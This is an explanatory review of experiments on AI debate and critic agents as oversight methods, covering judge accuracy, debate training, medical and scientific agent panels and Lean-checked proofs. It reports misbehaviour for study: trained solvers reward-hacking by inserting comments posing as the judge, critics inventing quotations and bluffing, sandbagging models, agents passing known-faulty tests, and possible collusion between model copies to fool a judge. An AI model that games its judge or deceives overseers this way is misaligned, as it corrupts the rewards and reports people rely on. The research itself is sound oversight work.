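Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4 to 76.6 percent. The study's title contrasts people, who corrected their judgements, with models, which didn't. But people had more room to improve because they knew less. Every model except Gemma was far more accurate than the human judges, both before and after the debate.

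Carro and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. They also suggest that Sonnet may be too close in ability to the debaters to benefit and that the small open models are too weak to evaluate the arguments. This would fit the conditions Elasky and colleagues describe and the results of Kenton and colleagues, in which debate could lower the accuracy of judges that were much weaker than the debaters or identical to them. However, Carro and colleagues did not measure how well the debaters could classify the claims, so they did not test the critic-advantage condition directly.

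When the experimenters told half the judges to hold a false belief, starting accuracy fell to around 50 percent, which left more room for improvement. Debate raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8 to 60.9 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3 to 60.1, but three other commercial models barely changed. The judges' instructions were to answer from the assigned viewpoint but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction, so these figures are weak evidence of how models handle mistakes they make on their own.

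In the COVID-19 study, by contrast, giving the judge a persona seemed to help. A GPT-4o judge with no persona was right after 69.8 percent of debates. When it was given the background and beliefs of one of the human participants, and the debaters could see that persona, it was right after 78.5 percent. The human judges were right after 70.1 percent. Many of these personas were sceptics, so it isn't obvious why they would make the model more accurate, and the result needs repeating with other models.

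### Must a debater disagree?

Irving and colleagues defined debate as a zero-sum game, but in Elasky and colleagues' experiments the critic can agree with the proposer, and both can win or both can lose. One objection is that this setup is a grader with an assistant rather than a debate. Oversight has to work even when a capable system argues for something false, and an experiment in which no model tries to do so can't show whether a judge would resist such arguments.

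One reason to let critics agree is that compulsory opposition can make judges reject correct answers. Kenton and colleagues tested an open debate, in which one debater picks its answer and the other must oppose it. Compared with open consultancy, judges were much better at rejecting the first debater's wrong choices but slightly worse at accepting its right ones, since they heard an argument against those as well. A critic that objects only when it sees a mistake avoids much of this problem. However, critics in Elasky and colleagues' tests erred mostly by endorsing wrong answers, and a critic that had to find fault might have caught some of those.

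Experiments that assign sides to debaters could make truth look easier to defend than it would be in practice. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models persuaded judges more often when they defended positions they already held. A debater assigned a falsehood usually doesn't believe it, so it may argue less persuasively than a model that is sincerely mistaken. Letting debaters choose their side doesn't guarantee sincerity, because the models in that study tended to choose the position that suited the judge's persona over the one they believed.

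The main issue is whether an agent gains by exposing the other's errors, and in experiments without training, no agent gains anything. Agreement between debaters is not the issue, since both may give the same answer even in the original game. The results of Elasky and colleagues are good evidence for a method of grading answers, but much weaker evidence about dishonest systems. Debates with assigned sides share part of this weakness, because a model told to defend a falsehood is following instructions, not pursuing its own aim.

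*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method without fixed opposing sides. Two agents that start with different answers look for the specific point on which they disagree, and after each turn either may adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions, judges weaker than the agents were right 62.1 percent of the time with this method and 49.2 percent with a debate between fixed sides. Picking one of the two answers at random would score about the same as the debate.

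Their theory explains why weak judges gain when the agents can switch answers. In a fixed-side debate, the judge must choose between two answers, and its accuracy is the probability q that it picks the right one. If the agents can switch, the judge usually accepts whatever they agree on, so its accuracy is roughly the chance that they agree on the right answer, plus q times the chance that they still disagree. For example, if they agree on the right answer in 50 percent of cases, agree on a wrong one in 30 percent and still disagree in 20 percent, the accuracy of a judge with q = 0.5 rises from 50 to 60 percent, but that of a judge with q = 0.75 drops from 75 to 65 percent.

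The judge contributes little to this improvement, most of which comes from the agents settling the question between themselves. The method therefore depends on the agents' honesty, which Jiang and colleagues assume. They say that debate is similarly vulnerable to dishonest agents, but dishonesty may affect the two methods differently. When agents search for agreement, a dishonest agent can persuade the honest one, as plausible false explanations often persuaded GPT-4o in the transcript studies, and the judge then sees two experts who agree. An honest agent can't give in during a fixed-side debate, so the judge at least hears its objection.

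## Experiments that train models by debate

In the experiments described so far, the judge's verdict had no effect on the debaters, so wrongly accepting one answer in ten only lowered the judge's accuracy. In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, the verdict is the reward for training the debaters by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. If the judge wrongly accepts a certain kind of answer, training produces more of that kind, so a rare error can become the norm. Debate can't be used to oversee the training of stronger models unless the judge stays accurate when debaters are trained on its verdicts.

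In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on grade-school maths without an opponent, using the model's own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers judged correct rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were actually correct stayed at about 20 percent. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning, because the gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason and started at 84 percent accuracy, the gap was only 9 points.

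A panel of three models from different developers, which accepted an answer only if all three did, still accepted 55 percent of the trained model's wrong answers. A single judge told to recompute the answer accepted 72 percent of the wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was assessing, it accepted only 1 percent. But this helps only if the judge can solve the problem, which a judge weaker than the solver often can't. If it can't, its own answer will rarely match a correct one, so it will reject good solutions along with bad ones.

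### Early training runs

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to argue for assigned answers about a text the judge couldn't see. They trained the judge at the same time, using the correct answers. The judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67 percent. But judges were not clearly more accurate with stronger debaters, so the gain seems to have come mainly from training the judge.

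In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters while keeping the judge fixed. They had Llama 3 8B write pairs of speeches and trained it towards whichever speech made the judge more confident in the speaker's side. This raised judge accuracy by 4 points. Consultants trained the same way also became more persuasive, but they did not make the judge more accurate. The debaters learned to quote almost twice as much of the text, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves.

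The results gave little evidence that rebuttals helped the judge. Averaged over training, the judge was right 68 percent of the time after hearing one consultant and 77 percent after a debate. It was right 75 percent of the time after reading speeches by two consultants, one for each answer, who never saw each other's arguments. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from hearing both sides.

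Both studies assigned the debaters their answers, so they could measure only whether the judge improved. They could not test whether training a model by debate improves the model's own answers, which is what a developer wants from it.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Google DeepMind researchers tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. Their debate has four steps:

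1. A solver, which is a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem.
2. A critic reads the solution and writes a short critique. It is the same model with a different prompt.
3. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reads both and votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is right.
4. If a share r of the votes favours the solver, the solver's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r. With six votes out of eight, they get 0.75 and 0.25.

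The two rewards always add up to 1, so the game works like the zero-sum one in the original proposal. Training updates the model that plays both roles but not the judge. The judge can solve about 67 percent of the problems by itself. The solver starts slightly below that and soon passes it. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that used them to set the reward.

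| What determines the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6 |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7 |
| True answers | 77.3 |

Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the first and last rows, or about 45 percent. The researchers calculate a 99.9 percent probability that training with debate reaches a higher peak than training without a critic. They acknowledge that this figure overstates the certainty, because the calculation treats repeated answers to the same problem as independent. It is also based on only four debate runs and three runs without a critic.

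### Why a stable judge matters more than two points

The researchers measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 if every verdict is correct and around 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Let TP be the number of right answers the judge accepts, FN the right ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts and TN the wrong ones it rejects. Then:

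MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

An example with invented numbers shows why they didn't just use the judge's accuracy. Suppose a solver gets 70 of 100 problems right throughout training but learns to make its wrong answers more convincing:

| Stage | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | Correct verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
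| Early | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 84% | 0.61 |
| Late | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 72% | 0.20 |

The reward has risen by a third although the solver is no better at mathematics. The judge is still correct 72 percent of the time, but that is only slightly better than the 70 percent it would score by accepting every answer. The fall in the MCC shows that it can now barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

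In the runs without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined while its reward kept rising. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. This matters more than the two-point difference, because only someone with the true answers could have stopped the runs without a critic at their peak of 72.6 percent. When nobody has those answers, a developer has to use whatever model training ends with.

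Some of this stability may come from slower learning. In the debate runs, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. This gave the solver less chance to discover the judge's weaknesses by any given step. A run without a critic, slowed by the same amount, would show how much this matters.

Solvers trained without a critic learned crude tricks, inserting comments in which they posed as the judge or the critic. About 90 percent of solutions contained such comments by 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Solvers trained with a critic didn't develop these tricks, though they still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

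Such tricks also seem to carry over easily to new problems. The gap in reward between training problems and new ones was much smaller when the reward was based on a judge's verdict than when it was based on true answers. The researchers suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few exploitable questions in a large training set could teach a model tricks that it then uses on many others.

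Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge had to pick the better of two solutions, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and didn't prevent the later decline.

### What a rebuttal adds

When Elasky and colleagues removed rebuttals from debates between untrained models, the verdicts barely changed. In preliminary training runs, the DeepMind researchers likewise saw no advantage in letting the solver answer the critique. They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself.

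With this judge, a rebuttal did help. The judge's MCC held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone and worst with neither, and the solver's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the solver was almost as accurate as it had been under the normal judge without a rebuttal.

The transcripts suggest a reason. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. A rebuttal lets the solver expose them. The solver's rebuttals relied more on capital letters and accusations than on reasoned argument, but the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had read both sides.

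### Keeping the critic from winning every time

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. In a blog post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers add that the solver's accuracy collapsed. A collapse is expected if the critic wins whatever the solver writes, because right and wrong solutions then earn the same reward, which leaves the solver nothing to learn from.

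They therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and deducted reward for going over. The limit applied only to the text the judge saw, so the critic could still reason at length beforehand. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the solver's accuracy remained stable. That was the longest limit they tested, so the game might also work with somewhat longer critiques. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

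Instructions to be honest made no lasting difference. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and another told it to present the strongest case against every solution. After training, critics with either prompt quibbled over the wording of problems and rarely conceded that a solution was correct. The reward overrode the prompt because a critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one.

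In their blog post, the researchers compare the ideal critic to a defence attorney, who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. They accept that the critic may lie, because they discard it after training and keep only the solver's first answer. This is reasonable as long as the judge can still tell good solutions from bad ones, but a critic that bluffs well will eventually undermine that ability.

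In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the solver fixed and used true answers to train critics to be truthful. The critics learned to classify solutions reasonably well but were slow to learn to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may change its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for a critic to learn from its reactions.

A similar experiment from the same year used Qwen3-30B-A3B as solver and critic, on easier competition problems. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. Accuracy can still rise in this situation because training compares several solutions to the same problem. If the judge accepts 10 percent of correct solutions and 2 percent of wrong ones, the correct solutions still receive more reward on average.

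The DeepMind researchers attribute the difference to the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems and judge solutions to them, and its reasoning was limited to 768 tokens, probably to leave room for improvement. The Qwen researchers blame the rules, under which the critic gains only from rejection, is not penalized for false objections and speaks last.

The second explanation fits the evidence better. DeepMind's basic game has the same rules, and its critic also dominated until the researchers limited how much it could write, even though the problems were hard enough to leave plenty to learn. The two experiments therefore agree more than their main results suggest. Debate can train a better solver, but the critic will probably exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

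*RLAC* (2025) describes a different restraint for tasks such as free-form writing. The critic names one requirement that it expects the text to fail, an outside validator checks that requirement, and the result is used to train both the writer and the critic. A forceful but false objection should earn the critic no reward. The method depends on the validator checking each point reliably, which is easy for a date or a line of code but much harder for a judgement about quality.

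### Selecting answers instead of training

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to test debate rules. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model then judged the debates.

The researchers simulated training by best-of-N selection, which draws N solutions at random and keeps the one the judge rates highest. In a pool of 50 solutions, the top-rated one has a 2 percent chance of selection with N = 1 and about an 18 percent chance, or 1 − (49/50)¹⁰, with N = 10. A larger N therefore imitates longer training towards what the judge rates highly. The researchers could also vary the selection pressure on the solver and the critic separately.

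The experiments used 28 questions from programming, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. Selecting solutions without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate on programming problems. On the puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic countered the decline on programming problems and also helped on proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Debate produced larger gains on programming problems and puzzles than giving the solver an equivalent number of extra thinking tokens.

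Selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference to the solver's accuracy. DeepMind's preliminary runs suggest that this result does not extend to training, because debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without one. A fixed critic would otherwise let developers avoid most of the problems with game balance.

Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning may give different results because selection compares answers to one question at a time, so a trick that works on one question can't spread to others. During training, a solver faces the same fixed critic thousands of times and can learn what that critic overlooks. The selection experiment was also too noisy to rule out a small benefit from stronger critics. Selection can screen out bad protocols before training with little compute, but a protocol that passes could still fail under reinforcement learning.

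### Prover-estimator debate in practice

In prover-estimator debate, one side breaks a claim into subclaims and the other gives each subclaim a probability. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to debate this way on reading questions. Stronger commercial models checked the final subclaims.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, so that the prover always faces an opponent close to its best. Guan and Hou followed this advice, with five estimator updates for each prover update. They also trained the estimator directly on whether each subclaim was true, which is more help than the theory requires. Their results still departed from the theory's assumptions:

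| What the theory assumes | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| The estimator gives accurate probabilities | Its errors varied widely, with no consistent improvement |
| The claim follows stably from its parts | Subclaims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support |
| Each side plays close to its best reply | The prover barely changed, and its reward stayed near zero or below |
| The final check is reliable | Rewards were only weakly related to correctness |

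Guan and Hou conclude that models can't learn the game's incentives through this kind of training, and that scale is not the only problem. Their evidence doesn't support the claim about scale. The estimator often gave probabilities near 50 percent even with the passage in front of it, and the prover struggled to write coherent subclaims. Both failures are to be expected from very small models, and Guan and Hou themselves list model size and shallow debates among their limitations.

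The prover never learned to play, so the experiment can't show whether playing well would make it honest. The experiment also included no deliberately hidden flaws, which the protocol is designed to handle. It does show that the requirements are hard to meet together. When the subclaims are poor, the final checks become unreliable, and both sides then learn from misleading rewards. Guan and Hou sensibly propose training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then letting the two sides compete.

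### What checkable mathematics leaves untested

The DeepMind researchers chose mathematics because they could compare every verdict with a known answer. Debate would be most useful on questions without known answers, such as whether a research plan is promising. On such questions, a critic's quibbles may be harder to dismiss, and the researchers expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from plausible or flattering ones. Success would also be harder to measure. The researchers suggest replacing the true answers with those of a stronger model that takes no part in training, but that model could share the judge's mistakes.

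Even in mathematics, the reward depended only on the final answer. In the theory, the judge checks only one disputed step, but a solver can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so a judge who finds a mistake in that step must still work out whether the answer is wrong.

No person judged these debates during training. The DeepMind researchers consider human verdicts impractical for long tasks and expect each generation of models to judge the next, while people write the rules and audit the results. Their experiment reasonably represents that arrangement, but it is weaker evidence about human judges, whose weaknesses differ from those of a smaller Gemini model. For example, Liu and colleagues found that changing only how one side presents its case can shift human verdicts. Training critics against human judges would reward them for finding such effects.

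The experiments also provide little evidence about models that learned to deceive before the debate began. The DeepMind researchers prompted the solver to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. They call this a mild test and suggest that solving the problem was the easier way to earn reward. A tendency learned in earlier training could be harder to remove. In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues reported that models already disposed to underperform recovered more slowly under debate training when judges were weaker or debates were longer.

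Debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win. The DeepMind researchers warn in their blog post that models that are already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, and that this might be especially easy for copies of one model. They therefore propose starting debate training while models are still too well aligned to collude. A developer would need some other way to check that the models are still that well aligned.

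## Reports from working systems with built-in critics

A developer can add a critic without training a model, by assigning one agent to find faults and running the whole system on realistic work. Microsoft has described such a system for medical diagnosis and Google has described one for scientific hypotheses, while Anthropic has described a team that relies on a proof checker instead. Good results are evidence that a critic helps only if the same system does worse without it.

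### A devil's advocate on a medical panel

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round. Dr. Challenger plays devil's advocate, looking for contrary evidence and proposing tests that could refute the leading diagnosis. Dr. Stewardship opposes expensive tests that would reveal little, and Dr. Checklist looks for inconsistencies. The panel then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

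The researchers tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The panel starts with two or three sentences about the patient. Another model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when the panel asks for it. If the panel requests a test that isn't in the file, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case.

One published transcript concerns a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling and thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels. After three rounds of questions, the panel's leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder. Its second was Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the tissues, and its third was lymphoma. The panel ordered a blood test for IgG4. Dr. Challenger said that bone involvement would point to Erdheim-Chester disease, but agreed to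 do the blood test first because it was quicker and cheaper.

The IgG4 level was normal, so the panel ranked Erdheim-Chester disease first and ordered a biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a test for a mutation. Dr. Challenger added that the X-rays would still be useful if the biopsy looked like lymphoma. All three results pointed to Erdheim-Chester disease, which was the correct diagnosis.

It is hard to see what Dr. Challenger changed here. The right disease was already second on the list, Dr. Test-Chooser had proposed the X-rays, and a blood test overturned the leading diagnosis. The gatekeeper made up the IgG4 level, the X-ray findings and the main biopsy report. Because it had access to the diagnosis, this evidence may have fit the disease more neatly than a real patient's would.

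The overall results were strong:

| Who diagnosed | Correct (%) | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (56 of the cases) | 19.9 | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3 | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| Panel using o3, with a budget | 79.9 | $2,396 |
| Panel using o3, no budget | 81.9 | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels, combined | 85.5 | $7,184 |

The comparison with physicians is weak evidence that the panel helps, because o3 alone beat them by a wide margin. The physicians were also generalists working without reference books, search engines or colleagues, on cases that a hospital would normally send to specialists.

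The unbudgeted panel was 3.3 percentage points more accurate than o3 alone, a difference of about ten cases that was not statistically significant. It also saved about $3,100 per case, which was significant. But the prompt for o3 alone didn't mention cost and told the model to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis. Telling o3 to economise might have saved much of that money. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel, and the average gain across models was 11 points.

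Combining several panels did raise o3's accuracy significantly. But like the early comparisons between debate and a single answer, this one compares several attempts with one, and it lacks a control that combines several runs of o3 alone. On the other hand, the model costs only about 15 cents per case, so doctors would care much more about the cost of the tests than about the computation, and the combined panels spent slightly less on tests than o3 alone.

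### Was it the challenger?

Nori and colleagues read cases in which the panel and o3 alone disagreed, and found that the panel often looked for evidence against its own view. They credit this to Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger together. In their main example, a patient hospitalised for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Dr. Hypothesis had raised the possibility of poisoning in the hospital, so the example is good evidence for listing alternatives early but no evidence for having a devil's advocate.

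None of the five published variants removes Dr. Challenger and keeps the other roles. They differ in whether the panel may ask questions, order tests or see a running cost, and in whether several panels work in parallel. The researchers ran one narrower test, on whether the panel should ask for several things at a time, and accuracy on 56 cases was 83.9 percent either way. The results therefore support the system as a whole but don't show whether its argumentative part helps.

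Removing one role would be a cheap experiment, because running the panel on all 304 cases would cost about $46 at 15 cents per case, not counting the gatekeeper and the model that grades the diagnoses. It would make sense to use a weaker model than o3, since the panel barely improves o3's results and there is little gain to attribute to any role. A second control could replace Dr. Challenger with another Dr. Hypothesis, to separate the effect of opposition from that of extra thought.

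The benchmark may also miss some of the challenger's value, because every patient in it has a disease worth publishing. In an ordinary clinic, the challenger might be most useful for talking the panel out of diagnosing a rare disease, and these cases can't measure that.

Microsoft published a larger study in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83 percent of the difficult journal cases, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians who could use reference materials, and on 80 percent of more typical emergency cases, compared with 47 percent. Begeek's *DxO : l’IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026) adds that performance depended heavily on the underlying model and that the system's gains were limited on the emergency cases. If so, most of the 33-point lead over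 physicians on those cases probably came from the model and not from the panel. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that compares the system's recommendations with those of the hospital's doctors. It should show whether the whole system is useful, but it won't isolate the effect of the devil's advocate either.

### Hypotheses in a tournament

Google's AI co-scientist proposes research hypotheses. Nobody can look up whether a new hypothesis is right, and laboratory tests are slow, so the system needs a way to decide which ones deserve a scientist's time. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes a Ranking agent that runs a tournament, comparing hypotheses in pairs and using debates of several turns for the top-ranked ones. The agent is more likely to pair similar hypotheses, and it gives priority to new and highly ranked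 ones.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. In an invented example, two hypotheses compete to explain why a bacterium survives an antibiotic. One, rated 1,300, is that the bacterium pumps the drug out. A newer one, rated 1,200, is that an enzyme breaks the drug down. The standard Elo formula gives the pump hypothesis a winning probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)), or 64 percent. If the enzyme hypothesis wins the debate, and a match can move a rating by at most 32 points, it gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, and the pump hypothesis loses the same number.

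A separate Reflection agent reads the tournament's results, looks for recurring weaknesses and uses them to improve its later reviews. An objection raised in one match can therefore improve reviews of hypotheses that weren't in that match. A simple vote lacks this advantage because it records no reasons.

But the ratings measure only how often the ranking model prefers a hypothesis. If the enzyme explanation is wrong but sounds better, and wins 60 percent of its debates with the pump explanation, its rating will settle about 70 points higher. More debates would measure that gap more precisely but wouldn't correct the error. Reviews that adapt to the tournament could spread the bias to new hypotheses, much as training a solver on a judge's verdicts passes on the judge's mistakes.

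*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, raises the same concern about debate scores, tournaments and reviewer agents, which usually amount to one model grading another. It treats the co-scientist as a rare exception because its developers report laboratory support for some of its hypotheses. In the invented example, a laboratory could look for fragments of the broken-down drug, and the result wouldn't depend on which explanation sounded better.

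Laboratory support is much better evidence than a high rating, but it is evidence for the whole system, including the underlying model and any scientists who helped choose the hypothesis. To find out what the debates add, researchers could test some low-ranked hypotheses alongside the top-ranked ones, without telling the experimenters which were which. If both groups succeeded equally often, the ranking would be useless. If the top group did better, the researchers would still have to compare the tournament with a simpler ranking method, such as averaging several independent scores.

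### A thousand agents and a proof assistant

The largest agent team Anthropic has published on had no devil's advocate. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) describes how 1,000 agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, so that a computer could check every step.

The agents had to prove a theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. One agent led 999 helpers and was told to split up the work. To prove a statement, a helper could claim the task in a shared database, write the proof in its own copy of the project and run Lean on it. If Lean rejected a step, the helper had to repair it. Once the proof compiled, the helper submitted it to the shared version, where a grader checked it. Other agents could then build on the proof without judging the argument themselves.

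Checking proofs in Lean protects the team from some of the failures in the discussion experiments. In the study of Japanese law, three agents dropped a correct answer after one of them raised a bad objection. Lean checks the proof itself, so its result isn't changed by a bad objection to a valid proof or by agreement among the agents on a false step.

The team finished in 28.7 hours. Anthropic's first formal proof, in September 2026, took a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days. The new team used about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as the first project, and its proof was a seventh as long. But the agents ran on a newer model and started with 47 lemmas (smaller proved results) from the earlier project. They also worked without the researcher's guidance and without Prove2Me, the platform that organised the first project. Because so much differed, the comparison can't show what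 made the second project faster. Martin calls it a toy experiment.

The first project came closest to testing a single component, which was coordination. Its early attempts failed because agents lost track of what had been done, and moving to Prove2Me solved the problem. The platform kept a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements it depended on, so agents could see which were ready to prove. This looks like an argument graph with only support relations, except that Lean checks each link and nobody has to invent a score for it.

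The clear hierarchy may have helped too. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, with defined inputs and outputs, and have trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived peers. Proving an assigned statement is a tool-like task, whereas most peer debates are closer to work between long-lived peers.

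### Arguing and checking

Lean's advantage over a critic that argues grows with the length of the work. Suppose a team writes 10,000 lemmas, 2 percent of them are false, and a reviewing model misses 5 percent of the false ones. Ten false lemmas would get through, and any proof that relied on one would be invalid. Lean would reject all 200 false lemmas, barring a bug in Lean itself.

In the MAI-DxO study, physicians regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the grading model on five. That is roughly 5 percent, a reasonable figure for a model that grades work. The model had been too strict in four of the five cases, so it rarely let a mistake through. However, it had been given the correct diagnosis, which a critic of new work would not have.

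Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. A wrong definition could make a hard theorem easy to prove. The agents received their definitions along with the statements, so they had little room to change what they were proving. When agents write the definitions too, someone has to read them, and a critic that argues about meaning would be useful.

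Testing code is a weaker check than running a proof assistant, because a test covers only the inputs its writer included. The test may also be wrong. In Vaid's experiments, agents saw that a visible test expected a wrong result, and many wrote programs that passed it anyway. A critic that argues can point out that a test is faulty.

Programs can also enforce a procedure without judging the content. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which each user had a separate agent and the agents shared something, such as a group food order. Some orders failed because of poor coordination. Blocking agents from placing an order until they had read their messages fixed more of the failed orders than rerunning them without the rule. This comparison shows that the rule did more than give the agents a second chance, and the MAI-DxO study lacks a control of this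 kind. Anthropic's team of 1,000 worked under a similar check that relied on a model's judgement. A classifier screened every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards.

Most questions in medicine and science have no equivalent of Lean, but they can be tested in ways that don't depend on anyone's opinion. The blood test changed the panel's view of the 63-year-old woman's case more than any of its members did. An arguing critic can help choose the test by asking which result would prove the leading answer wrong. This help matters little when a check takes seconds and costs almost nothing, because the agents can just run it, but much more when the check is a biopsy or months of laboratory work and only a few of the possible tests will be done.
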